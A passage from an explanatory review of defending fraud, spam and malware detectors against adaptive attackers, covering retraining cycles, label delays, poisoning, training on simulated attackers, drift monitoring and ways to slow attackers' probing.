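Choosing features by how well they classified last year's cases favours those that attackers have not yet bothered to change. Suppose an operator can add either a test for reused wording, which matches 80% of current scams, or a test for new domains, which matches 40%. If a new text costs $1, an aged domain costs $8 and each scam earns $5, every scammer will rewrite the text and none will buy an aged domain. The wording test will then catch nothing, but the domain test will still catch 40% of scams.

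*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) chooses features by how well they perform after the attacker and the operator have adapted to each other. It models a game in which the attacker changes the malicious cases and the operator then refits the detector. The game reaches equilibrium when the attacker would lose more than it gained from further disguise, and the operator could catch more only by flagging too many honest cases. In simulations, features that worked well at the start did not always work well at equilibrium.

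One of their examples is a detector that looks for hijacked computers by counting the emails each one sends. A spammer can evade it by sending fewer, but sending almost none earns almost nothing. The operator can't lower the limit too far, because some honest people send a lot of mail. The two sides settle on a rate that the spammer finds worthwhile and the operator has to tolerate. The feature no longer catches the spammer at that rate, but it still keeps the spammer from sending more. Removing a feature because it has stopped catching anyone can therefore bring the old attack back.

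If no set of features performs well enough at equilibrium, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues advise the operator to find new features or make the existing ones more costly to fake. In online lending, for example, claiming to own a home costs an applicant nothing. Checking the claim makes it costly to fake, and the lender can use the model to estimate how often such checks are worth making. Each check also delays honest applicants, which the lender has to take into account.

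## Retraining as a defence

Some attacks get past a detector whatever features it uses. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda, fraudsters gradually launch more of the attacks that succeed and fewer of those that fail. Fraud therefore shifts towards the attacks the detector misses, even if no individual fraudster learns anything and the unsuccessful ones give up. Operators usually respond by retraining the detector on newer labelled cases.

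### The retraining cycle

To retrain a detector, the operator collects recent cases, waits to learn which were malicious, fits a new version, tests it and puts it into use. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe this cycle for European card payments, based on the system of a company they worked with. Simple rules block the most obvious frauds at once. The company authorises the other payments, scores them with further rules and a trained model, and passes the most suspicious to investigators. The investigators phone the cardholders, label each payment as fraudulent or genuine, and block any card that a thief has used. At the end of the day, once enough labels have come in, the company refits the model.

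Investigators can also react without the model. They might write a rule that gives a payment a score of 0.95 if someone used the same card on another continent less than an hour earlier. A rule works as soon as somebody notices the pattern, but people tend to notice patterns that involve only a few features. The model can learn more complicated ones once it has enough labelled examples.

Large payment companies usually run a new version of a fraud model in "shadow" alongside the current one before it goes live, so it scores real payments without deciding any of them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this standard practice, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the payment company Adyen as an example. Banks may also need people to approve the change. *ChequeMark* (2026), a design for detecting fraudulent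 cheque deposits, proposes retraining on 12 months of labelled data after the relevant managers agree, though its developers have not yet deployed this part. A type of fraud that began a week before retraining could appear only in the latest 2% or so of that data.

Computing time matters less, unless each retraining takes longer than the interval between retrainings. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated an operator that could not start a new retraining until the last one had finished. Retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520, so the operator missed every second date and carried out about 10 of its 20 planned retrainings.

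### Waiting for labels

Waiting for labels is usually the slowest part of retraining. In payments, investigators' labels arrive within a day or so but cover very few cases. Most other labels depend on cardholders noticing and reporting fraud. *TRIDENT-Seq* gives the label delays for payments that Ant International handled in April and May 2026, counting frauds reported by 26 October.

| Days after the payment | Share of the frauds reported |
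|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a disputed payment, so the delay in confirming fraud has an upper limit. It's still long enough that payment companies often wait 120 days or more to judge a fraud model's performance, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

Honest payments need labels too, but customers don't report them. The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe labels a payment as honest if nobody disputes it within a set time. If Ant International set that time at 30 days, about a third of the frauds that are eventually reported would enter the training data as honest payments. Waiting longer would correct most of those labels, but the detector would then be learning from older fraud.

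A blocked payment can't produce a chargeback to label it as fraud, so the operator finds out about the frauds it let through but seldom about the honest customers it turned away. If a feature has been blocking one type of fraud for months, recent data may contain few examples of that fraud, and a model fitted only to those data could stop using the feature. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study of payment fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes a system that adds and removes blocking rules. To guard against this problem, the system removes a rule only if it does badly on recent cases and also fails on the older data that first justified it.

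Fraud labels are scarce even without these problems. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied card payments of which about 0.2% were fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Those 100 are the cards the model scores as most suspicious, so the fast labels don't cover frauds that score low. They are also a tiny fraction of the data, so they have little effect on a model trained on everything together.

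Their solution was to train one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then average the two estimates. On two datasets totalling more than 75 million payments, this gave more precise alerts than training a single model on the pooled labels. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) had already reported this advantage. The model trained only on investigators' labels also gave more precise alerts than the pooled model. However, it was by far the worst at ranking payments in general, as expected of a model trained almost entirely on suspicious ones.

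They measured the effect of waiting more directly by comparing two models, each trained on about a week of fully labelled payments. One used the latest week, which no real operator could do, and the other used payments at least a week old. The first did better on all three of their measures. More work by investigators made up for some of the delay. When the wait for ordinary labels rose from 7 to 15 days but the model could use 30 days of investigators' labels instead of 15, its alerts became more precise. The alerts also improved when investigators checked more than 100 cards a day, so hiring investigators is one way to speed up retraining.

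### What a new version can change

Retraining can mean refitting the points on the existing features, adding new features, or training on attacks that the operator has simulated. Refitting is sometimes not enough, as the earlier scam message shows. After the scammer changed the wording and the address, the message matched only two of the original four features, the new account and the week-old domain, and scored 4. The small business's message announcing its new website matches exactly the same two, so no choice of points can flag one message and pass the other.

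The operator can add the scammer's new text to its list of reused wording. The scam then scores 6 and the business still scores 4. This fix is quick, but the scammer can undo it with another rewrite, at a cost of 1. A feature that is hard to fake, such as whether the account's contacts know one another, would work for longer but take the operator more time to build and test. The same trade-off applies to the tests that Biggio and colleagues added to SpamAssassin, which caught some disguises designed to evade the older tests.

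An operator can retrain a detector without labelled examples of real evasion attacks by disguising known malicious cases itself and training the detector to catch them. The aim is to make attackers search longer for a way to evade it.

### How long a detector stays open

Suppose attackers need a days to find a way past a detector, and the operator then needs d days to close it. If they repeat this indefinitely, the detector is open for a share of the time equal to

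d / (a + d)

With a = 2 and d = 7, the result is 78%. It depends only on the ratio of a to d, so doubling the attackers' search time helps the defender as much as halving the repair time.

| Days to find a way through (a) | Days to close it (d) | Share of time open | Share if attackers search ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 78% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 14 | 7 | 33% | 50% |
| 14 | 1 | 7% | 7% |

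Either retraining in a day or adding features that take two weeks to get around would cut the open time to a third. Doing both would nearly eliminate it. In the last column, attackers start looking for the next way through as soon as they find one, instead of waiting until it closes. The share of time open is then d/a, up to 100%. Faster retraining and features that take longer to fake still have equal effects.

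The model also shows why retraining more often may achieve little. If labels take L days, the operator retrains every R days, and testing and release take r days, then

d ≈ L + R/2 + r

because labels arrive, on average, halfway between two retrainings. Here are the results for a = 2 and r = 1.

| Labels take | Retraining every 30 days | Retraining every day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | d = 46, open 96% | d = 31.5, open 94% |
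| 7 days | d = 23, open 92% | d = 8.5, open 81% |
| 1 day | d = 17, open 89% | d = 2.5, open 56% |

Switching to daily retraining gains an operator almost nothing if it relies on cardholders' reports, but a lot if its investigators label new frauds within a day. The larger gain depends on a day's labels being enough for the model to learn from, which is an assumption built into the formula.

The model treats a detector as either open or closed, but a real one is never fully either, and most attackers will keep failing while one group succeeds. Several groups may also be searching at once. If ten groups search independently at random, each needing 14 days on average, the first will succeed after 1.4 days on average, and the detector will be open 83% of the time if d is 7. The losses would be smaller than that sounds if only one group at a time knows how to evade the detector, and much larger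 if that group sells the method.

Time open also doesn't measure money lost. If an attacker can steal everything worth stealing in an afternoon, the loss is the same whether the operator takes one day or seven to respond. The model treats a as fixed, although it depends on what the operator changes. Refitting a spam filter after a rewrite may leave another rewrite just as easy, so that a stays at a few hours. The model also leaves out honest customers, though each repair may start to block some of them.

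### How detectors decay and recover

In the best tests of retraining, the detector learns only from cases older than those it is tested on. A random split would let it learn from later frauds too.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues created ten short streams of card payments, each with a sudden change made by joining data from two non-consecutive months. Between the first month and the second, a detector that used only delayed labels lost 12.5% of its precision (the share of checked cards that really were defrauded). A detector that also had a separate model for investigators' labels lost 7.7%. Both retrained every day, so the investigators' fresher labels probably account for most of the difference.

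At Coinbase, Tan and colleagues compared a fixed model with a copy they retrained periodically, using 16,140 payments from nine weeks. Labels took two weeks to arrive, and each model blocked 5% of payments. Retraining raised the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent and the share of frauds caught, each by about 4 percentage points, a modest gain.

In the eighth week, confirmed frauds jumped to 235, from between 38 and 90 in earlier weeks. Most came from one coordinated attack that used small payments. The retrained model caught 9 percentage points more of this attack than the unchanged one but still missed much of it. That week's labels arrived after the test ended, so even weekly retraining could not have used them. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent ones caught 38 points more than the unchanged model, without seeing any labelled examples of the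 attack. It blocked slightly more payments, about 6%, but the result held when every detector blocked 6%. However, on the 55 most valuable frauds, the language model did 16 points worse than the unchanged model. A detector that looks for departures from a customer's habits can therefore react to a sudden attack far faster than retraining can, but it doesn't replace the older kind of model.

Tan and colleagues also tried to shorten the cycle by having a second language model study each week's errors and propose new rules. An ordinary program then tested every rule on labelled payments and admitted at most five a week. The full system caught 12 points more fraud than the unchanged model. Another version, which let the language model write its lessons as untested free text, blocked 15% to 41% of all payments, depending on the language model used. Skipping the tests speeds up retraining, but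 in this case it would have made the detector unusable.

Ant International's experiment is the largest recent comparison on live payments. Between June and October 2026, the company randomly divided about 28 million payments among three models. One was a set of decision trees that the company kept refitting, using risk indicators it had built up over several years. Another, *TRIDENT-Seq*, reads the sequence of a customer's past events and was trained on unlabelled histories before being trained on fraud labels. Its chargeback rate by value was 38% lower than that of the refitted trees. Refitting old features was clearly not enough to match a model that used the data better, but the two models differed in so many ways that the experiment can't show which change mattered. The count of losses ended on 25 October, before many chargebacks on the latest payments had arrived, but that should affect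 all three models about equally.

The new model also needed fewer labels. Using unlabelled histories and 10% to 25% of the fraud labels, it ranked payments better than the same network trained on all the labels without those histories. That helps an operator start catching a new fraud before many victims have reported it.

In another 2026 test, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, retraining did not stop a fraud detector's performance from declining. The unchanged detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher but also declined. The detector was an isolation forest, which looks for unusual cases, so retraining may have updated what it treated as normal without making it much better at recognising fraud. Some of the retrained versions were apparently trained on data from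 later periods than the one they were tested on, which is impossible in practice, so even this small gain may be overstated.

#### Evidence from malware

Malware researchers have cleaner evidence. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of malicious and harmless files and tested it on each later month of a 14-month collection. In the last two months, the unchanged detector missed 3.8% of malware, while a copy retrained monthly missed 0.5%. Malware families that did not exist during the training period grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malicious files. The unchanged detector caught 70% to 96% of these, depending on the month, and 97% to 99% of the familiar ones.

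The unchanged detector also flagged more harmless files than intended in two of the months. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 0.1% of them, but it flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in the other. With monthly retraining, the rate stayed below 0.2% except in one month, when it reached 0.34%.

These results probably overstate how well retraining works against fraud. An analyst can run a suspicious file in a sealed environment and see what it does, while a bank often doesn't learn of a fraud until the customer reads a statement. New malware families also aren't always attempts to evade a particular detector, so the test mixes ordinary change with evasion.

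#### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

An operator can retrain at fixed intervals or when an alarm suggests that something is wrong. Dasari compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network intrusions and loan defaults, with a limited number of retrainings in each run. On the artificial data, a fixed schedule did 9 to 16 percentage points better than two kinds of alarm when the data changed suddenly or gradually. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a set level. When retraining was quick, random noise triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change, and none were left afterwards. The other alarm looked for a statistical shift in the errors and usually missed gradual changes. The alarms did slightly better than the fixed schedule when the data kept switching between two patterns, but that difference could have been chance.

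Full retraining added no benefit when the model made a small correction after every case. That result holds for a simple linear model that receives the correct label immediately after each prediction, and Dasari acknowledges that fraud detectors don't get labels this way.

Dasari also tried to include a public collection of 590,000 payments but had to drop it. Of its 428 features, 190 had clearly shifted between the first half and the second, yet detection did not consistently get worse. *ChequeMark* proposes an alarm that goes off when key features shift in this way, which on such data could repeatedly prompt unnecessary retraining. *ChequeMark* also warns that frequent retraining can make a detector worse.

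### Is relearning a weak solution?

In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik called repeated retraining "a weak solution". They argued that attackers evade quickly, while the operator has to pay for many labels each time it retrains. If the operator crowdsources those labels, some of the labelers may be working for the attackers. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), they added that neither periodically retraining on new data nor adding simulated attacks to the training data once makes a detector much more robust.

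The exposure model supports the first part of this argument. If a spammer can rewrite a message in an hour, no retraining cycle that depends on human labels will keep up. In the Coinbase attack, the damage was over before the labels arrived. But evasion isn't always quick. Facebook had no reports of attackers getting around its neighbour-based detector, which it retrains regularly.

Labels also cost less than they seem to, because operators produce many of them anyway. Investigators have to check suspicious payments to protect cardholders, and victims report fraud to get their money back. The objection about cost applies better to spam filters whose operators have to pay people to sort mail. Retraining is also worth doing even if it doesn't beat attackers, because honest customers change their habits too, and an unchanged detector would gradually start to block them. Li and Vorobeychik's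 criticism is fair if retraining is the only defence, but it isn't much of a reason to retrain less.

#### Poisoning through retraining

Retraining can let attackers influence a detector through the data it learns from. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so a filter that looks only at which words occur can't tell them apart. If recipients treat the harmless message as honest mail and the filter retrains on it, the pitch is more likely to get through. The attack works only if the filter retrains between the two mailings, and it is harder with words such as "Viagra" that already count heavily as signs of spam.

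The laboratory attack on SpamBayes described earlier uses spam full of ordinary words to make a retrained filter block legitimate mail. Careful labelling doesn't stop the attack, because the messages really are spam.

A subtler method uses a decoy, a distinctive but unnecessary feature that the attacker includes in every early attack and drops once the detector relies on it. Li and Vorobeychik also describe attacks that shift a detector at each retraining by too little to attract attention. An operator can catch a crude attempt by testing each new version on honest cases from before the attack, but a slow one may go undetected if the operator keeps replacing the test cases with newer ones.

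Payment detectors have a similar weakness even without a deliberate attack. Fraud that nobody reports in time enters the training data labelled as honest, so the detector learns to accept the frauds it is worst at catching. A fraudster could add to this on purpose by making small, legitimate purchases that resemble the planned fraud, but each one would cost money, and it would take a great many to influence a model trained on millions of payments.

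### Training on simulated attackers

An operator can also try to run through the attackers' next moves before they make them. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a procedure that works with any type of classifier:

1. Fit the detector to the labelled cases.
2. Let a simulated attacker disguise each malicious case as well as it can, given what each change costs.
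3. Add any new disguises to the training data, labelled as malicious, and fit the detector again.
4. Repeat until the attacker produces no new disguises.

In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. When it stops, the attacker's best disguises against the final detector are already in the training data. On the training cases, therefore,

loss against the simulated attacker ≤ loss on the original cases and all the added disguises

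where "loss" is the penalty for wrong verdicts that training tries to reduce. By reducing the right side, the procedure also limits the left. The guarantee fails if real attackers find better disguises than the simulated one, which is quite possible because finding the best disguise is often too hard to compute exactly.

With a list of 30 words from the Enron emails, the method did nearly as well as an exact solution that could handle only 10 to 30 features, and it ran much faster. In a larger test with 2,000 word frequencies and three types of classifier, the ordinary versions did badly when the spammer could make changes easily, while the retrained ones stayed accurate however easy or hard the changes were. Retraining barely reduced accuracy on undisguised cases. This is much better than ordinary retraining could achieve against a fast attacker, but the attacks in the test came from the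 same kind of simulation as those in training.

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) retrained three Android malware detectors in rounds like those above, using two kinds of simulated attack. One changed the feature values directly. The other changed the apps themselves, for example by replacing a suspicious command with an encoded version that the app decodes when it runs. Detectors trained on edited feature values gained little or no protection against the altered apps, and some became worse than before. Training on altered apps worked, and it sometimes protected against other ways of altering them. The gap between the two kinds of training reached 96%. The researchers also warn that too many rounds can fit a detector so closely to one attack that it misjudges ordinary cases.

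Retraining on edited feature values can work, but the edits have to be changes that a real attacker could make. Tong and colleagues kept their simulated attacker from changing the features that a malicious PDF file needs, and training on the edited values protected their detectors against real altered files. Realistic edits are fairly easy to simulate for a spam filter, since spammers also change words in the text. A bank should let its simulated thief choose the amount and time of a payment and then compute the other features itself, because a thief can't directly set the customer's average spending.

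Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, simulated how automated Twitter accounts might change over several generations. They wrote each account's history as a string of letters, one for each tweet, reply or retweet. Their program mixed and randomly altered groups of bots, and kept the groups whose shared patterns of actions most resembled those of human accounts. It could restrict the changes so that the bots still did their job, such as retweeting in bulk. The evolved bots escaped three leading detectors, and the researchers used them to identify features that might catch such bots in future.

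Bots evolved to act like people should be hard to catch by their actions, so their escapes are weak evidence of how real bots will change. An operator could test whether evolved bots resemble future ones by training a detector on bots evolved from one year's accounts and running it on the next year's real bots. If it caught more of them than a detector trained only on the older accounts, the operator would have gained time that faster labelling could not provide.

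## Monitoring and limiting what attackers learn

Retraining can correct only the mistakes that the operator has found, and the detector's output doesn't reveal them. When a disguised scam scores 4 against a threshold of 5, the log records a message that scored 4 and passed, just as it would for an honest message with the same score. If a detector flagged 1,000 payments last month and 600 this month, some fraudsters may have given up, or 400 frauds may now be getting through. The operator can't tell which from the log.

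Routine human review often misses the same cases as the classifier, because the classifier's score determines which cases people see. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a large online retailer whose fraud model scores payments from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves the 82.1% of payments that score below 500 and rejects the 3.2% above 617. Analysts mostly review the payments in between. A fraudster who lowers a payment's score from 510 to 490 usually avoids human review.

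To find missed attacks, an operator has to look beyond the flagged cases. These are the usual sources of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checking a random sample of passed cases | Any attack a reviewer can recognise | Rare attacks, and frauds that look honest to a person too | Reviewers' time |
| Customer reports and chargebacks | Attacks whose victims notice and complain | Unreported fraud, and recent fraud | Months of waiting |
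| Decoy accounts | Bulk attacks on strangers | Attacks on chosen victims | Keeping the decoys convincing |
| Shifts in scores or features | Large changes in the traffic | Attacks too small to move the totals | False alarms |
| Near-identical cases just under the threshold | Probing and lightly disguised campaigns | Tests spread over many accounts or run on a substitute model | Suspicion of honest customers who retry |

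### Checking passed cases at random

Suppose a million payments pass in a week, and reviewers check 10,000 of them at random and find 10 frauds. The estimated share of fraud is p = 0.1%, or 1,000 missed frauds in the million. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999/10,000) ≈ 0.062%

so the true number is probably between about 380 and 1,620. If the detector caught 1,000 frauds that week, it caught somewhere between 38% and 72% of the total. If missed fraud doubled the next week, reviewers would expect to find about 20 frauds in a new sample, and the difference between 10 and 20 could still be chance. Even if they found none, there could be up to about 300 among the million.

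Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many reviews it takes to estimate the share to within a fifth of its value.

| Share of passed cases that are malicious | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of items to review. Their reviewer judged about 600 online comments an hour, and at that speed reviewing the sample in the last row would take 160 hours. Payment fraud is often even rarer. The detector in the earlier example, which caught 900 of 1,000 frauds in a million payments, missed one fraud in about every 9,900 payments it passed. Reviewers would have to check about 485,000 of those payments, nearly half, to estimate that rate to within a fifth.

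Wei and colleagues reduce the work by sorting the passed cases into groups with a second model. Reviewers check more cases from the groups where the answer is most uncertain, and the operator then weights each group's result by the group's size. On news-site comments, where 4.1% of those that a simple filter passed were toxic, this cut reviews from 2,247 to about 940. A bad sorting model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because a person still labels every sampled case. An operator that sorts with the detector itself shouldn't expect as large a reduction, because successful disguises would land in the low-scoring groups that reviewers seldom check.

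Random checks work better for fake accounts and spam than for payments. Facebook used a random sample to estimate how many abusive accounts its neighbour-based detector removed, and abusive accounts were common enough in that sample to count reliably. A payment that a scammer has talked the customer into making may look honest even to a reviewer.

### Reports, chargebacks and decoys

Victims notice frauds that no reviewer would recognise, but only some victims complain. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes a three-month trial of Daredevil, a check that asked customers to verify their payment method when an app flagged a payment as suspicious. Daredevil passed 7,612 of these payments and blocked 4,862. Only 12 of the passed payments led to chargebacks, which the paper reports as a false negative rate of 0.16%.

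That figure is the share of passed payments that victims disputed, not the share of frauds that Daredevil missed. To calculate the share it missed, one would need to know how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent, and the app didn't share its data on wrongly blocked customers. If half of the blocked payments were fraudulent, Daredevil missed about 0.5% of the frauds it checked. The paper also warns that some victims may not have reported the charge. The count excludes frauds that the app never flagged as suspicious.

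How much the undercount matters depends on its size. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, treats the refund claims that banks accept as a lower bound on fraud, and also tests higher levels of fraud with the same staff and rules. Under one simple policy for blocking payments, victims lost about 12% of the money at stake, whether fraud was at the reported level or twice that. At five times the reported level, the six simulated analysts couldn't keep up, and losses under the policies tested rose to between 37% and 59%. The extra fraud resembled the reported kind, so the test doesn't cover unreported fraud that works differently.

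Operators can label nearly every contact with a decoy account as spam when it arrives, because nobody has an honest reason to contact an account that belongs to no one. Xu and colleagues mention two earlier research groups that used decoys on Twitter and Myspace to study how spammers behaved. But decoys attract attackers who contact strangers indiscriminately, so a detector trained mainly on decoy data would be best at catching the least careful spammers.

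### Operators' own figures

Much of the recent evidence from working systems is self-reported by operators. PYMNTS's *Most Firms Using Three or More AI Tools Stop 90% of Fraud* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten firms with at least three AI tools prevent 90% or more of fraud attempts from causing losses. PYMNTS's *59% of Firms With AI Fraud Defenses Stop Losses Before They Start* (2026) adds that such firms are nearly twice as likely to do so as firms without AI.

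A firm can count only the attempts it knows about. If it blocked 90 frauds and customers reported 10 more, it will say it stops 90% of fraud, but if another 20 went unreported, the true figure is 75%. Honest payments that the firm wrongly blocked may also count as stopped attempts, so a tool that blocks too much can raise the figure. Firms that buy several tools probably also differ from other firms in size and budget.

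The payment companies Stripe and Adyen monitor their own models, and Stripe relies partly on early signs from disputes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes both systems as proprietary, so outsiders can't check how many attacks they miss.

Published accuracy figures can mislead as well. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. Only 5.9% of the comments were toxic, so a filter that removed nothing would have classified about 94% correctly. Wei and colleagues propose that platforms report the share of harmful posts they catch and the share of their removals that are correct.

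### Shifts in scores and features

An operator can also watch the features and scores themselves, which requires no labels. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides cases into ranges and compares the share aᵢ of recent cases in each range with the share eᵢ of older ones:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 triggers an alarm. Suppose fraudsters send 0.1% of all payments, and all of them switch from data-centre addresses to home connections. If the share of payments from data centres was 2%, it falls to 1.9%, and the PSI is about 0.00005, thousands of times too small for an alarm. In December, the share of purchases from shops that are new to the customer might rise from 20% to 45%, which gives a PSI of 0.3 and an alarm without any change in fraud. Measuring the shift only among high-scoring or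 newly opened accounts would help, since fraud makes up more of those groups.

*Label-Free Detection* tested four monitors of this type on 1.37 million loans from 11 years. They responded when the test altered the features, but no measure changed when the test altered only which loans went bad, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. Fraud that copies existing honest payments closely enough therefore won't set off these alarms. Ordinary changes over the years also pushed the combined alarm to its maximum in the later periods.

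Drift detectors can raise alarms when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew a daily batch of records from the same data for 30 days. The Population Stability Index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and on 29 days with batches of 100, but almost never with 300 or more. A large bank can avoid this problem, but may face it when monitoring a new product or a small group of customers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single feature, averaged less than one false alarm a month at every batch size. It also detected a strong artificial shift on up to 90% of days, though the shift was in one feature, which suits a test that examines features one by one. Singh says that a stricter setting cut false alarms considerably, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it.

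### Do drift alarms track losses in accuracy?

An alarm is most useful if it goes off before the detector starts to miss more attacks. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, looked for such an early warning in six malware families. For each family, they trained a new decision tree every two months to separate it from harmless files, measured how much the tree's rules had changed, and compared that with the change in accuracy in the next period.

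The average correlation was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it varied by malware family. One signal had a correlation of 0.8 for wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu, so an operator who relied on it for both would have misread one of them. Some of these extremes may be due to chance, because each correlation was calculated from a handful of two-month periods. The best signal averaged 0.42 when the trees separated one malware family from another, but most detectors have to separate malware from harmless files.

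An operator who watches only totals can also fail to notice that it has begun to turn away one group of honest customers. In a simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), drift moved a fraud detector's false alarms from some groups of customers to others, but neither the total fraud loss nor the overall share of declined payments changed enough to raise an alarm. Making the simulated monitor's alarm rule one step stricter increased its average delay in detecting drift from 18 batches of payments to 35. A further step made it miss one drift in five.

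Even a correct alarm doesn't always improve the detector. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) simulated data streams with one sudden change, using four types of stream, three models and three alarms. All the models learned continuously, and an alarm also reset them. Alarms clearly helped when the change was severe. On one type of stream with a mild change, models that received a correct alarm made more errors than those that received none. False alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of the 36 combinations of stream, model and alarm, and with fewer in two. Later detection was associated with more errors in 23.

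*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) reached a partly different result. Missing a change did the most harm, but higher accuracy tended to go with more false alarms. The results may differ because this paper's classifier was rebuilt at every alarm, and rebuilding harms some models more than others. Both experiments responded to alarms automatically, but a fraud team can first check a sample of recent cases. This reduces the harm from a false alarm but delays the response to a real one.

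### Four phases of an attack

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes what an operator gains from noticing attacks early. It divides the contest between attackers and operators into four phases that repeat.

| Phase | What happens | Who wants it shorter | How the defender changes its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs unnoticed | Defender | User reports, searches for unusual patterns |
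| Detect | The defender has noticed and is building a response | Defender | Quick training and release of new models |
| Defense | The response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed | Attacker | Hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker looks for a way around it | Attacker | Features that cost more to change |

In one attack, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. When Facebook filtered those messages, the phishers added punctuation, code and images to disguise the text. Facebook then used the senders' internet addresses to detect the messages, so the phishers had to hire networks of hijacked computers.

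The system made 25 billion checks a day in March 2011, and engineers could load new features and models without restarting it. Stein and colleagues valued speed over accuracy because attacks grow quickly. They would rather accept 2% false positives today on an attack that affects 1,000 users than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. The system detected one phishing campaign they graphed in the campaign's eighth hour.

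User reports were Facebook's best evidence against malware that worked from the victim's own computer, because the internet address didn't reveal the attack. Attackers tried to manipulate the reports too, so Facebook limited how many each person could make and gave more weight to reports from people with a good record.

Hiding a response can be worth as much as making it faster. In the earlier model, attackers need a days to find a way past a detector, and the operator needs d days to close it. If attackers also take h days to notice that their old method has stopped working, the detector is open for a share of the time equal to

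d / (a + h + d)

With a = 2 and d = 7, the share falls from 78% to 44% if attackers take an extra week to notice a response. Facebook concealed some of its responses by letting a suspected phisher see messages that it hid from everyone else. It also tried to mislead attackers who used test accounts to check on their attacks. Stein and colleagues don't report how much time this gained, so the only evidence of its value so far is the reasoning and Facebook's own account.

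### Signs of probing

An attacker who learns by experiment leaves evidence. Lowd and Meek's method for finding a filter's limits produces pairs of messages that differ in one feature and get opposite verdicts, and honest people seldom send many such pairs. An operator can therefore group near-identical cases and look for groups in which some versions were caught and others scored just below the threshold.

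Suppose a filter with a threshold of 5 usually passes 1,000 messages a day that score between 4 and 5, and one day passes 1,300. If most of the extra 300 share a long stretch of text, someone is probably sending a campaign disguised just enough to pass. A careful spammer can avoid this increase by lowering the scores further, but that takes more effort.

Near-identical attempts don't prove bad intent, since honest customers also retry when a card fails. The operator's records also don't show any practice an attacker does on a substitute model.

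### Slowing the experiments

Operators can also make each test less informative or more expensive. Delaying verdicts slows attackers who choose each test after seeing the last result. Ten such tests take minutes if verdicts are instant and ten days if each verdict takes a day. But an attacker could send 1,000 versions at once and learn as much in a single day, so operators also have to limit the number of attempts.

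Lowd and Meek's spammer needed 10,000 tests against the easier filter. With a limit of 100 messages a day, those tests would take 100 days from one account but only one day from 100 accounts, and Stein and colleagues report that attackers open fake accounts in parallel for this reason. Limits therefore work better when they apply jointly to accounts that share a device or a card. They also have to be strict, since a limit of 50 queries did little to hinder Allagan and colleagues' simulated phisher.

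Varying a classifier's decisions confuses attackers, but Ke and colleagues found in an experiment that randomly reversing verdicts can misclassify many legitimate emails. An operator could limit this by varying only the verdicts near the threshold, where attackers concentrate their tests. If 1% of legitimate mail scores in that range and the operator reverses a tenth of those verdicts, the change affects 0.1% of legitimate mail.

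The attacker can cancel out much of the effect of random errors in the answers by repeating tests. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. The operator can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same message, but a small edit to the message may be enough to get a new answer.

### The cost to honest users

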